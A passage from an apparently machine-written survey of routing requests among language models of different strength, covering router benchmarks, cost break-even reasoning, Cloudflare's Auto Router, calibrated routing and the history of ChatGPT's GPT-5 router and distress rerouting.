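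Suppose a strong model answers 80% of history questions correctly and a weak one answers 70%, and the router can recognize a history question but cannot tell which ones the weak model will get wrong. Knowing only these averages, the router can maximize accuracy by always choosing the strong model, even though the weak model would have been sufficient for 70% of the questions. To choose the least capable sufficient model, the router would have to predict whether the weak model will answer each question correctly.

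Some pairs of leading routers picked different models on up to 70% of requests. Their scores were still similar because each router succeeded where the other failed about equally often.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether better training would help. They increased the training set for Nine-by-30k from 23,027 questions to 302,371, used a larger encoder, and trained the previously fixed encoder along with the rest of the router. Together, these changes raised the average accuracy of eight routers by 1.24 points, while the extra data alone added 0.47. The routers were still 13.3 points behind the oracle, and kNN matched their average once it had the extra data and the larger encoder.

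The researchers suggest giving routers part of a model's answer before they pick a model. That would make a router more like a cascade, with some of the same drawbacks.

### Routing collapse

A router that relies on averages can end up sending nearly every request to one or a few models, which researchers call routing collapse. Lai, Chen and Ye (2026), in *When LLM Routers Overpay*, studied it on RouterBench, which holds recorded answers from 11 models. As they raised the budget per request, several routers came to send almost every request to GPT-4, the strongest and most expensive model. The oracle used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of requests.

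Most routers score every model for each request and choose the model with the highest score. Lai and colleagues split that score into the model's average over all requests and an adjustment for the particular request. If GPT-4 averages 0.80 and a cheaper model averages 0.70, an adjustment of a few hundredths will never put the cheaper model first.

When an expensive model and a cheaper one were equally good, one common type of router preferred the expensive model 97.6% of the time. That figure was 98.6% with only the averages and close to 50%, the rate expected by chance, with only the adjustments. Two other types of router, including kNN, behaved similarly.

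*Breaking the Tie* (2026) instead attributes the problem to noisy training data, because whether a model gets a given question right is partly chance. It proposes training routers on results averaged over clusters of similar questions. Lai and colleagues' experiments suggest that noise is only part of the cause. When they added random noise to the scores, routers became erratic but did not favor expensive models. When they also gave more capable models a small bonus, the preference for the expensive model on RouterBench rose to 79.3%.

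LLMRouterBench's cost figures point to the same problem. On one set of math questions, Qwen3-235B got 78.9% right and GPT-5 got 82.2%, but GPT-5 cost about 20 times as much. RouteLLM, choosing between the two at its default threshold, spent 98% of what GPT-5 alone would have cost, so it must have sent nearly every question to GPT-5.

Routers can also collapse to the smallest model. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, trained three routers to choose among four sizes of Google's Gemma 4. They labeled each training request with the cheapest model that had answered it well, which is close to the principle's target. The smallest model was the right choice for 79.3% of the requests, and all three routers learned to choose it almost every time. The routers scored about 79% without learning anything useful about individual requests. A router trained on random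 numbers instead of request features did just as well.

Garg and Sagtani partly corrected this by weighting the rarer labels more heavily in training. The router then correctly labeled 55% of the requests that needed the largest model, but its overall accuracy fell to 41.6%.

These results mean that current routers do not minimize capability in practice. A router trained only on answer quality is not rewarded for choosing the weaker of two models that would both succeed. Training a router to pick the cheapest sufficient model can lead it to choose a cheap model even for requests that model cannot handle.

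Lai and colleagues' router, EquiRouter, is a step towards the principle. It learns to rank better models higher and to prefer the cheaper one when two are about equally good. This improved cost efficiency, and in Lu and colleagues' comparison EquiRouter was about as accurate as the other leading methods. A developer could in theory replace price with a measure of dangerous capability. But the router would still have to predict when two models are equally good for a request, which is hard for routers to do.

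### Disputes over the oracle gap

Other results are more favorable to routing. Feng and colleagues built a benchmark that adds long conversations, images, video and time series to the usual text questions. On it, learned routers scored 14.6% higher, in relative terms, than the strongest single model. The best routers in LLMRouterBench gained about 6% by the same measure with the small models and 4% with the flagship models.

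The difference may come partly from the baseline. Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to the mediocre results of always using the largest model, which does not necessarily have the best average score. If the largest model was their strongest baseline, as this explanation implies, it was easier to beat than the best single model in LLMRouterBench, which Li and colleagues chose after seeing the results. The wider range of tasks may also have helped, since routers are good at recognizing broad types of request. Both explanations are consistent with the finding that routers struggle to tell individual questions apart.

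A separate dispute is over whether the oracle's score means much, since it includes lucky guesses, which become more likely as the pool grows. On GPQA, an LLMRouterBench dataset of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the best small model got 59% right and the oracle got 97%. But if 20 models guessed at random and independently, at least one would be right 99.7% of the time.

Lu and colleagues tested for luck by collecting ten answers from each model to every test question in Nine-by-30k. They counted a model as correct on a question only if most of its answers were correct. The oracle's score fell from 82.7% to 81.7%, which left about 93% of the gap. Random variation between answers therefore explains little of the gap, at least with nine models. The test would not detect a model that makes the same lucky guess every time.

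Scoring errors are another possible source of the gap. Garg and Sagtani compared a language model judge's scores with scores based on official answer keys. On the MMLU exam questions, the judge put the largest Gemma model 15.9 points ahead of the smallest, while the answer key put it 28.9 points ahead. On the MedQA medical exam questions, the judge overstated the lead as 50.7 points instead of 40.4. It gave the larger models full marks for some confident, well-organized answers that reached the wrong conclusion.

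Garg and Sagtani also limited the length of answers, which cut off 65% of those on MMLU and 57% on MedQA. Some questions therefore seemed to be beyond every model only because the answers were incomplete. They conclude that published estimates of the potential gain from routing are substantially inflated. Their MMLU result doesn't fit this conclusion, because there the judge made the gain from a larger model look too small. They do show that such estimates are unreliable when they depend on a judge or on incomplete answers. Lu and colleagues scored nearly all of Nine-by-30k with fixed rules, so a biased judge cannot explain much of the gap there.

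The most fundamental objection is that the oracle uses information no router can have. Suppose two models each independently answer a random half of the questions correctly, and nothing in a question shows which model will answer it correctly. The oracle scores 75%, because at least one model is right that often, but no router can do better than 50%. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) therefore separates the oracle's lead over the best single model from the lead an ideal router could get from the request alone.

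They tested eight small models on four benchmarks. The oracle led the best single model by 9.7 to 30.7 points, and its lead remained positive on all four after they corrected for having picked the best model using the same data. The strongest router that saw only the request recovered between 7.5% and 14.4% of this lead. Their results do not show whether a better router could recover the rest or whether it is impossible to predict. If much of it is unpredictable, no system will be able to identify the weakest sufficient model before any model has answered.

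### Choosing the cheapest option that passes a test

An operator could test several routing setups and deploy the cheapest one that meets an overall standard, without having to judge every request perfectly. This applies the principle to whole setups, with price in place of capability. Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, using the recorded answers in RouterBench. Their standards set a maximum error rate and a minimum share of requests that the router had to answer instead of declining. One standard allowed errors on up to 30% of answered requests and required answers to at least 60% of all requests.

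The cheapest setup that passed the test failed to meet the standard on new requests in 32.2% of deployments. In those deployments, it missed the standard by 3.15 percentage points on average. Hu and colleagues built and tested the setups on separate data, so the setups had not memorized the test questions.

The failures occur because the rule picks the cheapest setup that passes the test. Cheaper setups use weaker models or decline more requests, so they tend to lie close to the limits. Some are slightly below the standard but pass by luck, and the rule often picks one of those.

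A safety margin mostly solves the problem. When Hu and colleagues required setups to clear both limits by five percentage points, and accepted some extra cost for a wider margin, the failure rate fell to 7.3%. With a ten-point margin, it fell to 1.8%. The operator pays more, and sometimes no setup qualifies. A developer who applies the principle would need a similar margin, and so would often use a somewhat stronger model than the task requires.

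### Upward and downward misrouting

Accuracy scores fall when a router picks a model too weak for a request, but not when it picks a stronger model than necessary and both would have answered correctly. The second error shows up only in the cost. Lai and colleagues measure the two separately, as quality errors and overpayment. For 94.7% of requests on RouterBench, differently priced models did equally well, so a router could use a stronger model than necessary on almost every request.

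For ordinary requests, downward misrouting matters more for safety than upward misrouting. If an operator adds a router to a service that used its strongest model for everything, a downward error gives the user a worse answer than before. After an upward error, the user gets the same model as before, and the operator only misses whatever safety a weaker model would have offered.

One of Garg and Sagtani's routers made 621 downward errors and only one upward error. It sent the smallest model a medical exam question about which supplement to recommend for a five-day-old breastfed boy. The model answered "Rickets", the disease that the supplement prevents. Both of the larger models that Garg and Sagtani checked answered correctly.

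Sending a query to a stronger model than it needs matters more when the user intends harm, because the attacker gets more capable help unless the strong model refuses. Overusing strong models is therefore fairly safe for a question about a newborn's health but dangerous for a request to break into a network. A benchmark that rewards correct answers would count competent help with the break-in as a success, and Kassem and colleagues point out that router benchmarks largely overlook safety and privacy.

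## Cloudflare's Auto Router: weighing what a mistake would cost

Most routers in academic benchmarks treat every wrong answer as equally bad. In autumn 2026 Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, released Auto Router, which also estimates how much a mistake would matter. It is in public beta as part of AI Gateway, a service developers use to send requests to models from different providers.

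### Four scores for each request

Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) describes a classifier that runs on the company's network and assesses each request. The router then weighs each model's expected quality against the price of its tokens. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026), the classifier scores complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context.

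The stakes score is unusual among the router's scores. "Delete last year's customer records" is a short, clear request that a small model could carry out, so a router that scored only difficulty would choose a weak model. A high stakes score favors a stronger model.

InfoQ reports that on Cloudflare's own benchmark, Auto Router cost a third as much as Claude Opus 5.5, but its success rate was ten percentage points lower. If 100 tasks cost $1 each on Opus 5.5, Auto Router would do them for about $33, saving $67, but about ten more would fail. The customer would save $6.70 for each extra failure, and so would save money overall only if fixing a failure cost less than that. An engineer paid $60 an hour would have to fix each one in less than seven minutes, or in about 20 seconds if the tasks cost 5 cents each on Opus 5.5.

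A success rate counts every failure equally, so it cannot show whether the stakes score works. Suppose a failure would cost the customer $1 on 90 of the 100 tasks and $1,000 on the other ten. Ten extra failures would cost $10 if they all fell among the $1 tasks and about $1,009 if they were spread evenly across all the tasks, but the success rate would be the same. To test the stakes score, a benchmark would have to weight each failure by the damage it does.

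### The break-even rule

The same reasoning works for a single request. Let *c*ₛ and *c*ᵥᵥ be the costs of using the strong and the weak model, *p*ₛ and *p*ᵥᵥ their chances of making an error, and *L* the loss from an error. The expected total cost is *c*ₛ + *p*ₛ*L* with the strong model and *c*ᵥᵥ + *p*ᵥᵥ*L* with the weak one. If the weak model makes more errors, it is the better choice when

*L* < (*c*ₛ − *c*ᵥᵥ) / (*p*ᵥᵥ − *p*ₛ)

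The weak model is worth using only if the money it saves exceeds the added chance of error times the loss from an error. If it saves 5 cents per request and makes errors on an additional 2% of requests, the break-even loss is $0.05 / 0.02 = $2.50 per error.

| Loss from one error | Expected loss from the extra errors, per request | Result of using the weak model |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $0.01 | Saves $0.04 |
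| $2.50 | $0.05 | Breaks even |
| $100 | $2.00 | Loses $1.95 |

An operator rarely knows how much a weaker model raises the chance of error on a given request, since routers are poor at predicting which questions a weak model will get wrong. Often a rough estimate is enough. If the weak model saves 5 cents and an error would lose 10 cents, the weak model is the better choice unless it raises the chance of error by more than 50 percentage points. If an error would lose $10,000, the weak model is the better choice only if it adds fewer than five errors per million requests, which hardly any operator could verify. The estimate matters most for requests between these extremes.

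At current prices, 5 cents is a generous figure for the saving. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) lists Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. A request with 7,500 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens therefore costs 5 cents, and only a free weak model could save that much. Opus 5.5 is also 20% cheaper than the previous version, Opus 5. When a strong model gets cheaper and the gap in errors stays the same, the break-even loss falls, so the weak model is worth using for fewer requests.

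The rule above leaves out misuse. If the weak model reduces the expected damage from misuse, the operator can add that reduction to the money saved. With 5 cents saved, 10 cents of expected misuse damage avoided and an error rate two percentage points higher, the break-even loss rises to $7.50. The misuse term is close to zero for an email assistant that only trusted staff use, but it could outweigh the other terms for a public chatbot that takes questions about pathogens.

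### Retries, reviews and developers' time

The price of a model call is only part of what a finished task costs. Eisele (2026), in *Automatic Model Routing and Why I Want a Say*, notes that repeated explanations and corrections can cancel out a cheap model's savings and take up the user's time. Eisele prefers to compare the cost of reaching a change the developer can accept. In Eisele's example, a hypothetical online service creates duplicate orders after a timeout. Finding the setting that controls retries may be easy, but a wrong repair could leave customers paying twice.

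Setting up the system costs money as well. *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) describes adapting the instructions to each model on a banking benchmark and, in one configuration, sending difficult situations to a larger model. The 7% figure excludes developers' time, and the method needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones. If the frontier model costs 5 cents a request, a 93% saving would repay $10,000 of development work after about 215,000 requests. The gateway company Manifest dropped its router in July 2026. *Everyone is building LLM routers, we deprecated ours* (Perez, 2026) recommends a single well-tested model for most uses.

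### RADE: net value within hard limits

Abbas and colleagues put several of these costs into one formula in November 2026. They call it risk-adjusted deployment efficiency, or RADE, and apply it to a whole system, including its checks and human reviewers. When everything is in dollars, it is

net value = value of correctly completed requests − (inference + retries + human review + expected losses from failures)

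The expected losses are the sum of each failure's probability times its damage, as in the Delegation Risk Framework. Human review can easily be the largest cost. If a review costs $1, and 10% of the weak model's answers need one compared with 2% of the strong model's, the weak model adds 8 cents per request in review costs, which more than cancels a 5-cent saving on inference.

Abbas and colleagues subtract costs from value because dividing value by cost can favor a cheap system that does very little. In their example, each correctly completed request is worth $1 and failures do no further damage.

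| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Requests completed correctly | 20% | 90% |
| Cost per request | $0.01 | $0.10 |
| Value divided by cost | 20 | 9 |
| Cost per correct completion | $0.05 | $0.11 |
| Net value per request | $0.19 | $0.80 |

Over 1,000 requests, the first system produces $200 of value for $10 and the second produces $900 for $100. The first has the better ratio of value to cost, but an operator would choose the second. The first would be the better choice only if a completed request were worth less than about 13 cents, which is the extra 9 cents per request divided by the extra 70 percentage points of completion.

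Abbas and colleagues leave harms with no defensible price, such as severe clinical errors and the disclosure of sensitive personal data, out of the net value calculation, because adding a severity score to an amount of money gives a number with no meaningful unit. Instead, the operator sets a maximum probability for each severe harm and rejects any system that exceeds it, however much money it saves. The operator then picks the remaining system with the highest net value. In RADE, limits on delay, computing resources and exposure of private data work the same way.

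Hard limits can rule out strong models as well as weak ones. A limit on severe clinical errors will usually exclude weaker models. An operator could also set a limit on giving an attacker useful help, which might exclude the strongest ones. If no model meets both limits, the system has to decline the request or pass it to a person.

Permissions also affect the loss from an error. Abbas and colleagues describe a customer support assistant that may draft an explanation of a refund but cannot issue the refund without a separate check. With that restriction, a bad answer results in an awkward email instead of a wrong payment. By reducing that loss, least privilege may make a weaker model good enough for the task.

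### Judging stakes by fixed rules

RADE requires an estimate of the damage a failure would cause. A general-purpose gateway can base that estimate on little besides the text of the request, while a company that routes its own work has more information to work with. Cloudflare (2026) described its own routing system in an April post about the AI agents that review its engineers' code. The system uses fixed rules in ordinary code, not a trained classifier, to decide how thorough each review should be.

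The system classifies a change of up to ten lines across no more than 20 files as "trivial". A trivial change gets one general reviewer and a coordinator, which combines the findings and makes the final judgment. The coordinator runs on Claude Sonnet instead of its usual, stronger model, Claude Opus. A change of up to 100 lines gets four agents, and a larger one gets at least seven. Any change to files whose location suggests passwords, encryption or other security matters gets the full review, even if it is one line long. Cloudflare says it would rather spend more on tokens than risk missing a vulnerability.

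In a full review, the specialist that looks for security flaws still runs on a mid-priced model, and only the coordinator uses the most capable one. Higher-stakes changes get more reviewers, but not every reviewer gets the strongest model. The rules are easy to inspect, and an engineer cannot persuade the system to ignore them. But they can miss risks unrelated to size or security. For example, they would classify a one-line change to the formula for customers' bills as trivial.

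### Stakes in long agent sessions

InfoQ reports that practitioners have questioned how well Auto Router would judge stakes in a long agent session. The router picks a model for each request, but an agent makes many requests during one job, and the importance of a step can depend on something much earlier. For example, a user might say at the start that a database holds live customer data, and a later step might be only "run the cleanup script", which looks routine on its own. The context-dependence score might flag that step, but recognizing that it depends on earlier text is easier than working out what the earlier text implies.

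TrueFoundry, which sells a rival gateway, classifies every turn, moves the conversation to a stronger model if a turn is harder, and keeps it there even if later turns are easier. This prevents a serious session from slipping back to a weak model, but it also uses the strong model for a lot of easy work. It also depends on the classifier detecting the important turn. TrueFoundry says the free version of its classifier sorts prompts by their shape, not their true difficulty.

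Tests at the small company Workloft suggest that early judgments of a job's difficulty do not stay accurate. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *The handoff that saved 3%, not 30%*, replayed logs of 20 real agent jobs to see how much they would save by switching to a cheaper model after planning. Their rule sent a job back to the strong model at any sign of difficulty, such as an error or a newly discovered file. It saved only 2.5% to 3.6%, because 38% of the steps after the switch were hard, and every job had a hard step well after that point. Running all the later steps on a cheap model would have saved 43% to 62%, but that would have included the hard steps.

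Five days later, Alfred and Bob also published *Cheap-to-Opus handoff* (2026), which reports on the opposite approach of starting on a cheap model and switching to a strong one if the job runs into trouble. They calculated a 93% saving, with no loss of quality, on jobs whose steps build on one another. But they did this by repricing logged steps, which does not show that the cheap model would have done the work as well. On batches of unrelated items, success fell by 63 to 77 points.

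Their detector looks for failed steps, repeated use of the same tool and unusually slow steps. These are signs that a model is struggling, but a model can make a high-stakes mistake without showing any of them. For example, a weak model that quickly deletes the wrong folder would appear to be doing well.

Switching models partway through a job is also expensive. An agent resends the whole history at every step, and *How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (Mane, 2026) cites an estimate that input makes up about 85% of a typical session's cost. Providers cache recently processed text and charge much less to reuse it. At the prices Franzen gives for Opus 5.5, reading 100,000 tokens from the cache costs 2 cents, while storing them there for the first time costs 50 cents. Moving a session of that length up to Opus 5.5 for one important step therefore costs about 50 cents before the model writes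 anything. If the move lowers the chance of error by two percentage points, it pays off only when an error would cost more than $25.

### CopRoute and calibrated guarantees

An operator who sets a limit on errors needs evidence that the system will stay within that limit. One way to get this evidence is calibration, which means adjusting the system on sample requests with known answers until its error rate meets a target. *CopRoute* (Kasa, Kasa and Gupta, 2026) calibrates a router that can send one request to several models.

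CopRoute first ranks the models by how many sample questions each gets right that the models before it got wrong. Like FrugalGPT's optimizer, this favors models that make different mistakes. For each new request, CopRoute calls the models in this order until the estimated chance that at least one of them is right is above a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 90% and the first two models have estimated chances of 80% and 70%. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 94%, so CopRoute stops after the second model.

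To calibrate the cutoff with 999 sample requests and a target of 5%, CopRoute picks the lowest cutoff at which every called model is wrong on no more than 49 requests. The formula adds one to both the failures and the requests, which gives 50/1,000, or 5%. If no cutoff passes, CopRoute returns "non-certified" instead of a router. On nine of ten datasets, it needed the fewest calls of any method tested at a target of 5%. At a target of 10%, it did so on eight. It made a median of 24% fewer calls than the leading earlier method with the same guarantee.

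The guarantee is that, on average, at least one of the called models will be right on 95% of new requests. It does not cover the final answer, because if two models disagree, something still has to choose between them and may choose the wrong one. A router can also meet the 95% average while constantly failing on one kind of request. And because the average is also taken over possible calibration samples, a router calibrated on an unlucky sample can call only models that are wrong on more than 5% of requests. Hu and colleagues tested wide safety margins, which guard against this.

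The guarantee also requires new requests to resemble the sample. If a router is calibrated on office questions, the guarantee doesn't cover medical ones, or questions from the same office after its staff start using the assistant for different work. Attackers are an extreme case because they can search for requests on which the system fails.

In CopRoute, Kasa and colleagues minimize the number of calls and count a call to the strongest model the same as a call to the weakest, so they do not minimize capability either.

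In principle, an operator could use the same kind of calibration to enforce RADE's hard limits, but calibrating for rare harms would require very large samples. For a limit of one severe error in 10,000 requests, the formula requires at least 9,999 labeled requests with no failures.

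## ChatGPT's GPT-5 router: automatic model choice for a mass audience

In August 2025 OpenAI put a router into ChatGPT, which more than 700 million people used each week. Developers who use a gateway such as Cloudflare's can read its logs and change its settings, but ChatGPT's users had no logs, and many did not know that there was more than one model.

### How the router chose

Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users picked a model from a menu that included GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the menu a "very confusing mess" (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). GPT-5 replaced it with a router that chose between a fast model for most questions and a slower one, GPT-5 Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers.

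According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the router chose a model based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, whether it needed tools, and any explicit instruction such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on records of when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and how often answers were correct.

Users' model switches and preferences are useful evidence only when users can tell a good answer from a bad one. Someone who believes a fluent but wrong answer about a tax deadline has no reason to switch models. The router's training then either misses the mistake or counts the answer as evidence that the fast model was good enough.

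A separate rule switched users to a smaller "mini" version of the model once they reached a usage limit, regardless of what they asked, so even a serious request could go to the weaker model. OpenAI kept this arrangement for later models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a help page from mid-2026, subscribers to Plus and the cheaper Go plan could send 160 messages every three hours before ChatGPT switched them to the mini model.

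### Failures that users could not see

The router broke on launch day, August 7. Altman wrote the next day that the "autoswitcher" had been down for "a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (reposted in Willison, 2025). He also promised to adjust the boundary between the two models so that users would get the right one more often, which suggests that the router chose the wrong model too often even when it was working.

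Many users had assumed that GPT-5 was a single model, so they mistook a broken router for a bad model. Goldman quotes Anand Chowdhary, a startup founder, as saying, "When routing hits, it feels like magic. When it whiffs, it feels broken." Some complaints had little to do with routing. People missed GPT-4o, which some had treated as a friend or therapist, and William Falcon of Lightning AI thought that GPT-5 was not much better than GPT-4.

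Outsiders could not tell these causes apart, because a broken router, a router that misjudges difficulty and a router that saves money at the user's expense all give worse answers than the user expected. Jiaxuan You, who studies routing at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, told Goldman that the router might be sending parts of one query to different models and combining their answers, but he could not confirm it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports that some users suspected OpenAI of steering expensive requests to cheaper models.

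By August 12, OpenAI had added a choice between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" and brought back GPT-4o for paying users. People could also hover over the "Regenerate" button to see which model had answered, but they normally saw only one answer, so they could not tell whether the other model would have done better. Researchers can count misrouted requests because they have every model's answer to every test question.

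Less dramatic faults can last longer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe one that affected thinking time, the setting for how long a reasoning model works before it answers. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the "Standard" and "Light" settings because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also shortened "Extended" by accident and did not restore it until February 4, so users who had chosen more thinking got less than before for 25 days.

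### Speed, cost and the rollback

The router got more people to use reasoning models. Shortly after the launch, Altman said that the share of free users reaching one had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. These increases suggest that manual choice had left many people with a weaker model than they needed for their questions. But the figures don't show how many people needed a reasoning model, or how many needed one and were still given the fast model.

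On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for Free and Go users, who then got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast model, unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI said the aim was "to maximize choice" and told WIRED that these users preferred the standard chat experience. A source also told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily active users, because reasoning models could take minutes to respond. The Decoder, which summarized WIRED's report, added that sending more requests to reasoning models was expensive for OpenAI.

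Waiting takes up the user's time, so it is reasonable to include speed in the standard an answer has to meet. Someone who wants a substitute for buttermilk would probably take a good answer in three seconds over a slightly better one in three minutes, while someone asking whether two medicines are safe together would probably wait. Daily user counts are a poor guide to this difference, because a person who gets a quick wrong answer about medicines and doesn't notice may well come back the next day.

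The rollback moved hundreds of millions of people to a less capable default, as the principle of the least capable sufficient model might recommend, but OpenAI did this for every kind of question without checking whether the fast model was sufficient for each. The option to select Thinking offered limited protection, since fewer than 1% of free users had used a reasoning model when they had to choose one themselves.

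Companies that buy ChatGPT for their staff could make a similar tradeoff. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* describes a setting that let an administrator send the router's reasoning requests to the smaller Thinking mini, which used no credits. The router could then correctly identify a question as hard and still send it to a weaker model than OpenAI had intended for such questions.

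Models improve so quickly that even the weakest model in a new family can be better than the previous default. In August 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family, the default for free users. Paying users got the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests on financial, medical and legal prompts, answers with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with Luna than with the outgoing default, GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026).

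Free users thus got a much more accurate model than before, but it made about a fifth more errors than the model paying users got. We can't tell from these percentages whether Luna is sufficient for a medical question, because they don't include how often the old model was wrong.

### Model choice under GPT-6.2

OpenAI also gradually retired the router for most paying users. In March 2026 it moved the automatic option into a configuration menu, and on September 14 it ended automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro subscribers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page updated after the release of GPT-6.2 in November, describes the current arrangement.

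| Plan | How ChatGPT decides how much to think |
|---|---|
| Free and Go | Answers quickly with Luna unless the user presses "Think", which makes Luna reason for longer |
| Plus | The user picks Instant, Medium or High |
| Pro | The user picks any of those, Extra High or the separate GPT-6 Pro |
| Business | The user picks from the same levels as on Pro, and a setting controls whether Instant adds thinking automatically |

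OpenAI's help page lists GPT-5.6 Luna as the version free users get, but a release note from October lists GPT-6 Luna.

For most users, the choice is now how long a model thinks. When a subscriber selects GPT-6, for example, GPT-6 Sol answers at every level from Instant to Extra High. This is close to OpenAI's plan, stated at the launch of GPT-5, to eventually combine fast answers and reasoning in a single model. Choosing a sufficient level of capability still matters, because a model that thinks for longer can solve harder problems. Users now have to make that choice themselves, and they often can't judge a question's difficulty as well as a router can.

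ChatGPT still switches models automatically in some cases. When subscribers to the $200 Pro plan use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT moves them to GPT-5.6 Thinking at the Medium level. When OpenAI retired the router for Plus and Pro, it also noted that ChatGPT could still switch models "for safety purposes".

### Sending distressed users to a stronger model

Switching models for safety began with users in emotional distress. On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the user had picked. Its main example was conversations that showed signs of acute distress.

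OpenAI's stated reason was that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate with adversarial prompts. It trains them with a method it calls deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about written safety rules before it answers. The announcement referred to tests of these claims but gave no figures, and the claims were about safety guidelines in general, not conversations with distressed people.

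Users objected once OpenAI began testing the system later that month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged "strong reactions" in a statement that Willison (2025) also reposted. Turley explained that ChatGPT switched models for individual messages and that the change was temporary. He also said ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, so users who did not ask might never know it had switched.

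The complaints came from people using GPT-4o, which OpenAI had restored weeks earlier because they wanted it back. Those who confided in it were among the most likely to write the emotional messages that triggered a switch. For them, getting a more careful answer from a different model could feel like losing the one they had chosen.

False positives would have made this worse, because real emergencies are a tiny share of messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is 500 per million. A detector that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of all other messages would flag 450 messages correctly and 9,995 by mistake, about 22 false alarms for each real one. OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates, but it acknowledged that finding a useful share of real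 cases means accepting some false positives.

When a router switches to a stronger model, a false alarm mostly makes the user wait longer and changes the tone of the response, so the developer can use a more sensitive detector.

OpenAI soon changed which model received these conversations. On October 3 it updated GPT-5 Instant with advice from mental health experts and reported that Instant now handled distress as well as GPT-5 Thinking did. From then on, ChatGPT sent these conversations to Instant if the user had selected Auto or a model without reasoning, so that help would arrive sooner. OpenAI was using the least capable sufficient model, since it preferred the weaker model for its speed once that model met the standard.

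OpenAI published test results on October 27. Its automated tests used more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas and measured how often the model behaved as OpenAI wanted. Clinicians also compared the updated model's answers with GPT-4o's.

| Area | Earlier GPT-5, desired behavior | Updated GPT-5, desired behavior | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
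|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% | 42% |

OpenAI chose conversations in which models were likely to fail, so failure rates in ordinary use would be much lower. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of the answers they rated, which shows that the standard is open to dispute.

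The results compare old and new versions of GPT-5. They don't compare the fast model with the reasoning model at the time of the September announcement, which is the comparison that would justify the original policy. They do show that more training can make a model much safer with distressed users without replacing it with a stronger one. The only support for the claim that Instant had caught up with Thinking is OpenAI's own statement.

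The December rollback ended distress routing for free users, according to The Decoder, and OpenAI justified this by citing GPT-5.2 Instant's better scores on safety benchmarks. The loss was probably smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI had already been sending most conversations involving distress to a fast model since October.

Another weakness of routing one message at a time is that a message can look harmless without the conversation that came before it. In May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier warning signs. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and ChatGPT uses them in its answers only when there is a serious safety concern. A specialized model can therefore inform an answer without taking over the conversation.

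At launch, OpenAI classified GPT-5 Thinking as "High capability" in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but it added classifiers and monitors as a precaution. It therefore did not treat GPT-5 Thinking as the safer model for every purpose. Yet the router normally favored the reasoning model for complex requests, which may well include dangerous questions about virology.

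Stronger reasoning can help a model notice warning signs in a distressed person and follow its guidelines, but it can also help someone trying to make a pathogen. Suspected cyber misuse raises a similar concern about what a user might do with the model's help, and OpenAI later began rerouting those requests to a weaker model.

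## SCRouterBench: whether weaker models are safer

Sending a risky request to a weaker model reduces risk only if that model handles it more safely than the stronger one would. Most router benchmarks cannot test this, because they give each answer a single quality score. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*, scored usefulness and security separately and found that models ranked quite differently on the two.

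### Two scores for every model

Researchers at Pennsylvania State University built SCRouterBench, a benchmark of 38,869 queries. About half are ordinary questions in areas such as mathematics and science, and models are scored on whether their answers are correct or useful. The rest are security queries, where a model scores well by, for example, refusing a harmful request or ignoring a malicious instruction.

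Twelve open-weight models, with 0.8 billion to 70 billion parameters, answered every query under 12 length settings. Eleven settings included an instruction to stay within a set length, from 10 to 4,000 tokens, and the twelfth had no length instruction. These runs, together with runs on another 2,753 queries from unfamiliar sources, produced about six million scored answers.

In SCRouterBench, "security" covers much more than attacks. Only 7,000 of the 18,987 security queries involve harmful requests, cyber risks, jailbreaks or prompt injection. The others test for toxic language, stereotypes, leaks of personal information, fairness, moral judgment and resistance to misleading examples. Some of these tests reward ability as much as caution. The fairness test, for instance, gives a model credit for correctly predicting a person's income. A high security score doesn't necessarily mean that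 a model refuses to help attackers.

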